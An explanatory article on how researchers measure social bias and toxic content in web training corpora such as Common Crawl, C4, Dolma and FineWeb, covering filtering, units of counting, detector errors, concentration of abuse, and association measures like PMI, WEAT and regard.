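# Frequency distributions of social bias and toxic content in web training corpora

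## Web corpora and what is counted in them

A web corpus is a very large body of text copied from web pages and cleaned. Developers of language models use such corpora for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The text includes stereotypes about groups such as women, Muslims and old people, as well as slurs, threats and pornography. Researchers count both kinds of material, partly to explain how models behave and partly to decide what developers should remove. A common view is that stereotypes are spread thinly through ordinary writing, while the worst abuse is concentrated in a small share of pages.

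In pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability. The procedure treats insults and recipes alike, as text to predict. It usually makes one pass over the corpus, or a few, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The result is a base model, and later training, called post-training, shapes how it answers people.

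### Common Crawl

Much of the web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. Its crawler downloads pages, follows their links to find new ones, and builds an archive that anyone can use for free. More than 80 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens came from this archive (Baack, 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*). The August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

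Common Crawl's archive covers only part of the web, though people often call it a copy of the internet and its staff keep correcting them. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked on the organisation's mailing list what share of the open web the archive covers. One reply was "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because websites now generate pages on request and the total has no limit. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl added that the crawl is "by no means comprehensive". Common Crawl (2026) finds it hard to work out what fraction of the pages it has even for a single website.

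Common Crawl is not a fair sample of the web. Since 2017 its crawler has chosen pages mainly by harmonic centrality, which scores a domain by how close other domains are to it in the network of links. A domain that links to it directly adds 1 to the score, one that is two links away adds a half, and so on. High-scoring domains are more likely to be included in a crawl, and the crawler collects more of their pages, so communities that few others link to tend to be left out. The crawl also favors English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

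Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its data. Its director told Baack in mid-2023 that someone might want to use the data to measure how common hate speech is in a given country, so classifying content was "up to the downstream user". The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes the policy the same way and points out that text useful for studying hate speech is bad for training a model. Staff remove only spam, by hand if necessary, because the crawler can get stuck in networks of junk pages. Common Crawl has since published quality and topic labels that IBM produced, but filtering is still left to users.

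### From crawl to corpus

A saved web page is HTML code, most of which no reader ever sees. Text extraction software pulls out the readable text and is meant to leave out menus, cookie notices and similar page elements. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that several well-known corpora started from the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Penedo and colleagues found that these files kept too much menu text, ran their own extraction on the raw HTML, and trained better models on the result. Leftover menu text also affects word counts. If the "Women / Men / Kids" menu of a clothing shop survives extraction, it adds mentions of women and men although nobody was writing about either.

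The next step is language selection, in which a program estimates how likely each page is to be in English and the developer keeps pages above some cutoff. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of Common Crawl's documents passed the cutoff Penedo and colleagues used. Counts on corpora filtered this way describe only English writing.

Developers differ most in how they filter. Some filters apply crude rules, such as dropping lines that don't end in a punctuation mark. Others use a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses whose presence removes a page. Quality filters are typically programs trained to keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or another reference text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, dislike the word "quality" and call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological". This seems fair, since a page can be unlike Wikipedia because it is gibberish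 or because its author writes in a different register.

The last step, deduplication, removes copies. These are common because Common Crawl revisits pages and the web has many mirrors and templates. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents counted as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any one group matched. Two documents with a similarity of *s* match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77 per cent when *s* is 0.75.

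More deduplication did not produce a better corpus. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls at once, they lost as much as 90 per cent of the oldest crawls. In the 2013 crawl they examined, the remaining text was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They chose to deduplicate each crawl separately, so a page that appears in twenty crawls can still appear twenty times in their corpus.

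These steps remove most of the material. For RefinedWeb, another corpus built from Common Crawl, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the language filter removed about half the documents, and that quality filtering and deduplication each roughly halved what remained. A count on a finished corpus therefore covers only what one team chose to keep, and can't be used as an estimate for Common Crawl, let alone the web.

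Four finished corpora come up again and again in research on bias and toxicity:

- C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", comes from Google and from a single crawl of 2019. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words".
- The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, mixes web pages with books, papers, code and other sources. Its Common Crawl portion went through a filter that favoured pages resembling those that Reddit users had upvoted.
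- Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about three trillion tokens of web pages, code, Reddit posts, papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Its makers filtered the web pages and the Reddit posts for toxicity sentence by sentence.
- FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, holds 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites.

### Bias and toxicity

For counting purposes, social bias is a pattern across many texts. The sentence "The nurse finished her shift" is harmless on its own, but if nurses are "she" in nine sentences out of ten across a billion pages, the corpus links nursing with women, and a model trained on it can learn that link. Deleting any one of these sentences would not remove the link. Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in FineWeb, where words for religions often appeared with words for intimacy, as in "christian dating"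 and "jewish singles". An advert for a Christian dating site isn't hostile to Christians, and the skew is visible only across many texts.

Toxic content is text that is itself abusive, hateful or sexually explicit, or that promotes harm. A person can judge whether a single paragraph is toxic, though people won't always agree. Soldaini and colleagues point out that toxicity has no single definition, that definitions vary with the task and with who is building the dataset, and that annotators' own beliefs affect what they mark. For Dolma, they trained one detector for "hate" and another for "NSFW" material. The word list used to filter C4 is meant mostly to catch pornography, so two audits can both report "toxic" pages but be counting rather different kinds of text.

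A medical article about sexual assault or a history of lynching uses much of the vocabulary of toxic text without being toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) calls such material topical content and counts it separately. Studies that rely on word lists generally can't distinguish it from toxic text.

In practice, bias and toxicity overlap more than these definitions suggest. "Women can't do maths" is a stereotype and, by many definitions, also toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* classifies bias, along with misinformation, as "ideological" toxic content. Baack uses "representation bias" to describe whose writing is in the data at all. All three uses are legitimate, but they require different counts: how often groups and traits appear together, how many passages state a prejudice outright, and how much text comes from each community.

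Fairness researchers also divide the harms that can follow into representational and allocative. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, whether by demeaning it, stereotyping it or leaving it out. A model that always writes the engineer as a man is one example. Allocative harm concerns who gets something, such as a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed, and a hiring tool causes it by ranking women's applications lower. Some authors count a system that works badly for speakers of one dialect as a case of representational harm, while others put it in a separate category. Corpus counts bear most directly on portrayal. A skewed corpus leads to allocative harm only if a model picks up the skew and an institution acts on the model's output.

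### Units of counting

Prevalence is the share of units that have some property. The unit can be a website, a page (researchers usually say "document"), a sentence or a token, and the choice can change the measured prevalence by a factor of ten or more.

The measured rate of abuse in a corpus depends on the unit counted. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages from 50 websites, with 25,000 sentences and 500,000 tokens in all. The only abuse is on one website, a forum, where 40 pages each contain two abusive ten-token sentences. Abuse then appears on 2 per cent of websites and 4 per cent of pages, and makes up 0.32 per cent of sentences and 0.16 per cent of tokens.

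Real corpora show the same thing because documents differ so much in length. These shares follow from the totals that Soldaini and colleagues give for Dolma:

| Source | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Reddit | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| GitHub (code) | 4.8% | 13.4% |
| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.14% | 0.14% |
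| Project Gutenberg (books) | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Reddit's share of Dolma is three times as large by document as by token. If abuse were more common in Reddit posts than elsewhere, counting by document would give Dolma a higher rate of abuse than counting by token. The old novels from Project Gutenberg, which may contain Victorian attitudes, make up a tiny share of the documents, but their share of the tokens is about 150 times larger. Since pretraining goes token by token, the share of tokens is probably the closest measure of how much of the training a given kind of text takes up. For deletion, which often happens a page at a time, the share of pages is the useful figure.

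The share of documents counted as toxic also depends on how sentence-level results are combined. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran a toxicity detector on each sentence of ten corpora and called a document toxic if the detector flagged any sentence. This rule makes longer documents more likely to be counted as toxic. If the detector flagged one sentence in a thousand at random, about 1 per cent of ten-sentence pages would count as toxic, compared with about 18 per cent of documents with two hundred sentences. This may partly explain why their method marks a larger share of academic papers than of C4's web pages as toxic, since the median paper in their collection is about twenty times as long as the median C4 page.

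### Detectors and their errors

Nobody can read billions of pages, so software labels them. The simplest method is to search for words on a list. The usual alternative is a classifier, a program that has learned from examples labelled by people and gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1. Researchers then choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds on the same web text. Their filters removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of it at 0.4, and between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent at 0.0004. They chose 0.4 because they needed the tokens.

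Three measures describe a detector's errors. Suppose a batch of 1,000 comments contains 80 abusive ones, and a detector flags 50 comments, of which 40 are abusive. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are abusive, is 80 per cent. Its recall, the share of abusive comments that it flags, is 50 per cent, since it caught 40 out of 80. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that it flags, is 10 out of 920, or about 1 per cent. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Both depend on the ten harmless comments that were flagged, but precision is calculated over the 50 flagged comments and the false positive rate over the 920 harmless ones. Using the share of comments flagged to estimate the prevalence of abuse would give 5 per cent, when the true figure is 8 per cent.

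Precision is easy to check by reading a sample of a hundred flagged items. Elazar and colleagues did this for the patterns they used to find personal data in C4. The pattern for email addresses was right 99 times out of 100, while the pattern for IP addresses was right 56 times, often because it matched strings such as software version numbers. Recall is much harder to check because the missed items are somewhere in the unflagged text, which is nearly all of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues call recall "challenging to estimate" even for personal data, which includes items such as email addresses that are far more regular in form than insults.

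Toxicity counts for C4 show how much results can depend on the detector. A classifier marked 5.75 per cent of documents as toxic, while a word list marked 0.01 per cent. C4's makers had already used their own word list to remove pages, so almost no matches remained for a second list.

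## Diffuse and concentrated distributions

Two corpora can contain the same amount of abuse and need different treatment. If 1 per cent of sentences are abusive, they might all come from one forum, or there might be an abusive comment at the bottom of most pages. The abuse is concentrated if a small set of pages or websites holds most of it. It is diffuse if it occurs in small amounts on so many pages that no small set accounts for much of it. Most real cases probably fall in between, and three measures help to show where.

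### Three measures

The threshold curve gives, for each possible score, the share of pages that a detector rates at that score or higher. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports one point on this curve for two corpora of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector, gave a score of 0.5 or more to 4.3 per cent of the pages in GPT-2's training corpus and 2.1 per cent of those in an open imitation of it. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) classes about 2.6 per cent of a Chinese corpus as toxic, but it uses a cutoff of 0.99, and a single point on each curve doesn't determine the curve's shape. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish the whole distribution of scores with each new corpus, and there seems to be little reason not to.

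The top share is the fraction of all toxic text that appears on the worst 1 per cent of pages. To compute it, one ranks the pages by how many toxic tokens they contain, adds up the toxic tokens in the top 1 per cent, and divides by the total number of toxic tokens in the corpus. If fewer than 1 per cent of pages contain any toxic text, the worst 1 per cent contain all of it, so anything rare enough will look concentrated by page.

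The same calculation works for websites, but because websites differ enormously in size, a website's share of the abuse is informative only when compared with its share of all text, measured in the same unit. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, reports that eight hosts (roughly, websites) supply 33.4 per cent of the tokens in its HTML pages but only 4.5 per cent of the documents. If abuse were spread evenly across those tokens, the eight hosts would still hold a third of it.

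Associations need a different measure, the gap between two conditional frequencies. Write *p*(nurse | she) for the share of sentences containing "she" that also contain "nurse". The gap is then

*p*(nurse | she) − *p*(nurse | he).

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a ratio, dividing the frequency for one group by the average over comparable groups. Both measures describe the whole corpus, not any single page.

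### Three invented corpora

Three hypothetical corpora each contain a million sentences, divided into 10,000 pages of 100 sentences. In corpus A, every sentence on 100 of the pages is abusive and the other pages are clean. In corpus B, every page has exactly one abusive sentence. Corpus C contains no abuse. "She" and "he" each appear in 100,000 of its sentences, but "nurse" appears in 6,000 of the sentences with "she" and only 1,000 of those with "he", never twice on the same page. A and B have no such skew.

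| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive sentences | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Pages with any abuse | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Pages at least half abusive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of abuse on the worst 1% of pages | 100% | 1% | undefined |
| Gap for "nurse" | 0 | 0 | 5 points |
| Text lost by deleting every page with abuse | 1% | 100% | 0% |

An audit that reports only the share of abusive sentences would give the same result for A and B. Deleting every page that contains abuse would remove very little of A but nearly all of B. C has no such pages, so the deletion would leave its gap unchanged.

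Corpus B can still be filtered, however. Deleting sentences instead of pages, as Dolma did, would remove 1 per cent of either corpus but leave gaps in the remaining text.

Deletion can even close the gap in C. Removing 5,000 of the 6,000 sentences that pair "nurse" with "she" brings both frequencies to about 1 per cent and deletes half a per cent of the corpus, whereas removing the pages they are on would delete half the corpus. Any 5,000 of these sentences would close the gap equally well. The sentences removed are just like those that stay, so no detector that examines one sentence at a time could choose between them. This is rebalancing, and it requires a target for the corpus, while ordinary filtering requires only a decision about each item.

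Concentration by page doesn't guarantee concentration by website. Suppose the pages of A come from 100 websites of equal size. The 100 abusive pages could make up one entire website, which a blocklist with a single entry would remove. They could also be spread across all the websites, one page on each, and then blocking every affected website would remove the whole corpus.

### Frequency and severity

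None of these measures shows how bad the text is. A Perspective score estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, so a crude insult can score higher than a courteous argument for deporting a minority. The text at the top of the threshold curve is what the detector rates most likely to be toxic, which isn't necessarily the worst.

Detectors that do grade severity can be very inaccurate at the top of the scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one that gave 4.7 per cent of the web documents it rated a harm score of 3 or more, where 5 means severe. A second annotation of 975 documents it had rated severe confirmed that rating for only 2.7 per cent and found 61 per cent harmless. The false alarms included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Of the documents with a score of 3, 85 per cent also got a lower score the second time, so the 4.7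 per cent figure is probably much too high.

High frequency and high severity need not go together. A single page of child sexual abuse material is a serious problem even in a corpus of a billion pages. The skew in Corpus C runs through thousands of sentences, none of which would bother anyone.

### Hard cases

In the invented corpora every sentence is plainly abusive or plainly not. Real pages are less obliging.

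Counts of toxic text can miss racist pages that contain no slurs. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) used language models to search a sample of Dolma for extremist text, and Mattheis, who studies extremism, then read 30 of the results. One text that Mattheis coded as right-wing extremist is an essay promoting a book about South Africa. It reads like an opinion column, contains no slurs, and argues that apartheid-era legal institutions were preferable to those that followed. The page is toxic if the definition covers what a text promotes, but a word list would miss it. Better detectors may miss such text as well. *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Sovereign Citizens Movement on Telegram* (2024) ran Perspective on the channels of an extremist movement and found that they did not use toxic language. If polite racism is more widely scattered than the crude kind, which seems likely,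 such counts will make toxic text look more concentrated than it is.

A news report that quotes hate speech contains an abusive sentence, but the page as a whole is topical content, so the right label depends on whether sentences or pages are being labeled. Detectors handle such pages badly, and *Towards Safer Pretraining* traces most of its classifier's false alarms to them. On hate and violence, that classifier reached a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44, against 0.92 and 0.88 on sexual content. Four of the 30 texts that Mattheis read were news stories. One of the documents that Mattheis confirmed as extremist or hateful came from an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. The archive exists to expose these groups, but a page of their chat is still hateful without the surrounding website, so for pretraining it probably belongs with the toxic text.

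A page that criticises a stereotype has to mention it. "It is lazy to associate Muslims with terrorism" adds one to the count of sentences that pair the two, so the page widens the measured gap even though it isn't toxic. Udagawa and colleagues reduce this problem by also recording regard, which is whether a sentence speaks well or badly of the group. They would keep a sentence that begins "Not every white person is racist" but thin out sentences such as a report of three white men who made racist comments during an assault, although both put "white" near "racist". The rule is sensible, though it thins out ordinary crime reporting. Toxicity detectors also misclassify criticism. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes the wrongful removal of posts that counter hate speech to systems confusing the mention of hateful language with its use.

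The hardest case may be an occupational association that matches employment statistics. Suppose women hold six in seven nursing jobs in the country that corpus C comes from. Then C matches the workforce, but the gap is still 5 points because the formula uses only data from the corpus. Whether the gap is a bias depends on the target, which more counting can't determine. Someone who wants text to match the workforce will leave C alone, while someone who wants "nurse" to carry no information about gender will change it. Even with an accurate average, a system that assumes every nurse is a woman would be wrong about one nurse in seven.

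### The argument from shape to remedy

Udagawa and colleagues put the case for treating toxicity and bias differently in a few sentences. "White people are racists" is harmful by itself, so a classifier can find it and a developer can remove it. A phrase about people "protesting racist white police officers" appears in good news articles, and becomes a problem only when the corpus has too many like it. Spelled out, with the premise about concentration that people often add, the argument runs:

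1. One can tell that a passage is toxic from that passage alone. (Partly a matter of definition, partly empirical.)
2. Most toxic text is on a small share of pages or websites. (Empirical.)
3. Deleting those pages costs a model little else of value. (Empirical.)
4. A stereotyped association is a difference between frequencies in the whole corpus, so no single page has it. (True by definition.)
5. The sentences behind an association are scattered over a large share of pages, and most are harmless and useful. (Empirical.)
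6. Changing how often groups and traits occur together changes what a model learns. (Empirical.)
7. So developers should delete toxic pages and rebalance associations.

There is also an unstated value judgement, that the association ought to be weaker, which the nurses show is open to dispute.

Whether deletion is suitable depends less on how concentrated the toxic content is than on whether each toxic passage can be recognised on its own. Abuse in Corpus B is as diffuse as it can be, yet deleting it sentence by sentence still works. Concentration determines how much harmless text is deleted along with the toxic passages.

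Stereotypes appear in respectable text as well as on pornographic and far-right websites. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind much filtering, which is that models can't reproduce the stereotypes found on such websites if developers remove them all. This would address both bias and toxicity if stereotypes came mainly from those websites. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) tested articles from the *New York Times* instead. It used them to train word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, and measured how strongly the embeddings linked men with science and women with the arts. The score was 1.35, where 0 means no link.

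In the same experiment, removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the link cut the score to 0.11. This doesn't rule out diffuse bias. An association is a difference, so removing text from only one side can cancel it, as removing half a per cent of the sentences did in corpus C. The 10,000 articles needn't contain most of the stereotyped writing. Other articles pushed the score in the opposite direction, so the contributions don't add up like shares of toxic text. The list was also drawn up for one association, and a different association would presumably need a different list.

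Associations vary between publishers. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera's. A developer could therefore shift this association by choosing which websites to include, but Dodge and colleagues expect it to be very hard to control many biases at once that way.

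Experiments with trained models are needed to determine whether deletion has few downsides and whether rebalancing changes models. Udagawa and colleagues did not pretrain a model on their rebalanced text, because of the cost.

### Concentration by website

No published audit appears to report how much of the toxic text in a large web corpus comes from the worst 1 per cent of websites, so the evidence is indirect.

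Some evidence shows that toxic text is more common in certain kinds of source. In the open imitation of GPT-2's corpus, *RealToxicityPrompts* found that less reliable news sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic pages, though the correlation was modest (−0.35). At least 3 per cent of the corpus's pages had been shared on Reddit communities that Reddit has banned or restricted, and these pages were substantially more toxic than the rest. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) classified pages from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by topic and found toxic content most common in adult material and online communities. Pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protest also had high toxicity scores, but most of them were news.

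Notorious websites supply very little of the text in web corpora. According to Gizmodo, the white supremacist site Stormfront ranked 27,505th among sites in C4, and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004 per cent of the tokens. That is about 62,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. C4's word list had probably removed many of Kiwi Farms' pages, so the site's share of the raw crawl may well have been larger. Still, blocking well-known sites can't remove much of the text that detectors flag.

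Toxicity on Twitter can be compared across users instead of websites. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that it was skewed across accounts. Most users had low average toxicity scores, but a significant fraction had posted at least some highly toxic tweets.

Nikolaev and Mattheis provide the most direct check on a pretraining corpus. Of the 30 texts that Mattheis read, 16 were extremist or hateful, each from a different website. Several of these websites were ordinary political blogs. The most obviously extremist websites had only one document each in the sample of 200,000, while Kiwi Farms had five. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that website statistics have limited value for screening.

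That may be right, but 16 documents are weak evidence. The sample included only about one in 25,000 Dolma documents, so even a website with 25,000 pages would be expected to appear only once. If all the extremist text in Dolma came in equal amounts from 100 websites, 16 random documents would still come from 16 different websites about 28 per cent of the time. With 1,000 websites, the figure is 89 per cent. One per cent of the domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl is 331,000, so extremist text found on only 1,000 websites would be extremely concentrated. This check could hardly have been used to distinguish that from no concentration at all.

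## How stereotyped associations are measured and how common they are

Researchers measure stereotyped associations by counting words across a whole corpus and comparing the counts for different groups. They do this in several ways, two of which give opposite impressions of how web text portrays white people.

### Conditional frequencies and PMI

In a hypothetical corpus of a million sentences, "nurse" appears in 1,000 sentences, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 150,000. "Nurse" appears with "she" in 300 sentences and with "he" in 50.

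"Nurse" appears in six times as many sentences with "she" as with "he", but comparing raw counts understates the skew because "he" is more common. "Nurse" appears in 0.3 per cent of the sentences with "she" and about 0.033 per cent of those with "he", a ratio of nine. The difference is only 0.27 percentage points. Such differences are always small for rare words, and most job names are rare, so a ratio is usually more informative.

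PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares each count with what chance predicts. If "nurse" and "she" were unrelated, the share of sentences with both would be 0.001 × 0.1, which is 100 sentences in the million. The corpus has three times as many:

PMI(nurse, she) = log₂ [*p*(nurse, she) / (*p*(nurse) × *p*(she))] = log₂ (0.0003 / 0.0001) ≈ +1.58 bits.

A PMI of zero means two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and each extra bit doubles the rate. For "he", 150 sentences would be expected by chance and the corpus has 50, a third as many, so the PMI is about −1.58 bits.

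Subtracting one PMI from the other gives 3.17 bits, which is log₂ 9. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that *p*(nurse) cancels out, so the difference between two PMIs is always the logarithm of the ratio of conditional frequencies. The methods are therefore equivalent for comparing two groups, but PMI also gives a score for each group on its own. Here "nurse" is unusually common near "she" and unusually rare near "he", which the ratio of nine doesn't show.

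Words can occur together many times and still have a negative pointwise mutual information (PMI), which means they co-occur less often than chance would predict. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) examined GAP, a gender-balanced set of Wikipedia passages. Masculine pronouns occurred 702 times with occupations stereotyped as male, but the average PMI for those occupations was −0.08, slightly below chance.

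Researchers must also decide how close two words have to be to count as a pair. Some count only pairs within the same sentence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) counts pairs up to 40 words apart to compare the corpus with model preferences. A wide window catches "nurse" and "she" in "The nurse sat down. She was tired", which a sentence-level count misses, but it also picks up more unrelated pairs.

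PMI is unreliable for rare pairs. If chance predicts 0.1 sentences with a given pair and one turns up, that single sentence gives a PMI of +3.3 bits, more than twice the score for "nurse" and "she". If none turns up, the PMI is minus infinity. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) therefore ignores words that occur with the group's name fewer than three times. Another remedy, positive PMI, replaces every negative score with zero. That would change the nurse scores to 1.58 and 0 and halve the difference between them, because it discards the evidence that "nurse" is rare near "he".

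### Embedding association tests

Two words can also be linked without appearing together. "Boat" and "ship" seldom appear in the same sentence, but they appear near the same words. Word embeddings capture this kind of link by representing each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings are with cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. In one set of embeddings trained on Common Crawl, "scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher", 0.204 to "smart" and 0.036 to "instead".

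*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, draft of August 2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings. In the original test, people sort words by pressing keys, and they are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The draft replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. It represented each concept with a small set of words, because most words have more than one meaning and comparing two single words is noisy. The sets came from the original psychological studies, so they were not chosen to produce a particular result in embeddings.

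The final version appeared in 2017, without the "necessarily" in its title. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, call the method the Word Embedding Association Test. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For every target word *w*, one computes

*s*(*w*) = mean similarity of *w* to A − mean similarity of *w* to B.

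The effect size is the mean of *s* over X minus the mean of *s* over Y, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all target words.

Suppose X is "engineer" and "physicist", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A is a list of male words and B is a list of female words. If the four values of *s* are 0.06, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.06, the means differ by 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.051 and the effect size is 1.96, out of a maximum of 2. Dividing all four values by ten leaves the effect size at 1.96, although every word is then almost equally close to both lists. A high score therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, even if the difference between them is small, and it can't be converted into a number of sentences.

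Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on embeddings that others had trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, and all ten came out as they had in people. Flowers were more pleasant than insects, European American names were more pleasant than African American names, and women's names were closer to family words while men's were closer to career words. The smallest effect size was 1.06. (The score of 1.35 for *New York Times* articles, mentioned earlier, is on the same scale.)

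Some of these associations match facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in that job. But Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online media represent women as younger than men across occupations, though the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work.

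### "People" and men

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) compared 30 words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. They used word embeddings trained on 630 billion words from 2.96 billion pages of a 2017 web crawl.

Words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women. The average difference in similarity was only 0.017 on a scale that goes up to 1, but it was consistent enough to give an effect size of 0.465, which psychologists would call medium. The researchers measured similarity instead of counting "he" and "she" because writers have long used "he" for a person of unknown gender, and a count couldn't separate that convention from other causes. The results were similar when they dropped words such as "he" and "man" that can refer to anyone.

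They then tested words for character traits. Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "sympathetic", than to traits considered typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both. This fits the idea that writers treat men as the default, with any human trait available to them. A single score for the difference between the two groups would miss this asymmetry and wrongly suggest that this corpus links men with male traits and women with female traits.

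### Direct and indirect co-occurrence

An embedding mixes direct links, where two words occur together, with indirect links, where they occur near the same other words. Apsel and Jones (2025) separated the two in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*. They repeated the ten tests on a C4 sample of 67.2 million tokens after cleaning, and replaced cosine similarity with count-based measures. For direct links, they used positive PMI within five words on either side. For indirect links, they listed each word's strongest neighbours and scored the overlap between the two lists.

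Nine of the ten associations appeared in the direct counts and five in the indirect ones. The table leaves out two further tests of names and race. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Association | Embeddings (Caliskan and colleagues) | Direct (Apsel and Jones) | Indirect (Apsel and Jones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.39 |
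| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Men's names career, women's names family | 1.81 | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Maths male, arts female | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.45* |
| Science male, arts female | 1.24 | 1.33 | 0.25* |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.38 | 0.34* | 1.71 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.56* |

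If an association comes from words occurring together, someone editing the corpus can find those sentences and remove some or add others. An indirect association doesn't come from such sentences. The link between mental illness and impermanence, for instance, would remain even if the editor removed every sentence that mentions both.

The labels in the left-hand column are also a little misleading. In the direct counts, both Black and White names occurred more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and the bias score came from a wider margin for White names. The career result came entirely from women's names, which occurred less with career words and more with family words than men's names did. Men's names occurred equally with both.

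### Regard in Common Crawl

Regard measures how a sentence portrays the group it mentions, which none of these counts do. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, originally to judge sentences written by language models. Regard can be positive, neutral or negative, and it differs from sentiment, which is the tone of the whole sentence. Two sentiment analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, though most readers would think less of XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but shows positive regard.

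When people labelled the same sentences for sentiment and for regard (the attitude a sentence conveys towards a demographic group), the labels had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how much respect someone enjoyed and 0.70 for sentences about jobs. Sentiment is therefore a decent substitute for regard where writers openly praise or insult someone. It is a worse one for sentences about jobs, where the wording is usually neutral and the stereotype lies in which job the person is given.

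Udagawa and colleagues measured regard in training text. They sampled more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl, split them into sentences, and searched for 97 keywords in 10 classes, including race, nationality, religion and disability, but not age. Many matches did not refer to people, such as "Asian cuisine", "vegan nail color" and female fireflies. To remove these, they wrote a short definition for each keyword, had a large language model judge 1,000 sentences per keyword against it, and trained a smaller model on the judgements. They built the regard classifier in a similar way and analysed up to 100,000 sentences for each keyword.

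The first score, the frequency ratio, divides how often a word appears in sentences about one group by its average frequency across all groups in the class. For "arab", the highest-scoring words were mostly proper nouns, including "Palestinian", "Israeli", "Syrian" and "Lebanon". The class for race and ethnicity has seven keywords, so the score can't exceed seven, and a word gets close to that only if writers hardly use it about the other six groups. Place names and nationalities easily meet this condition, so the list mostly reflects where Arabs live rather than stereotypes about them. "Terrorist" presumably scores lower because writers use it about other groups too.

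The second score joins frequency with regard. For negative regard, it is the smaller of two numbers:

- the frequency ratio just described;
- the share of negative sentences among those that contain both the word and the group, divided by the average share for the three kinds of regard.

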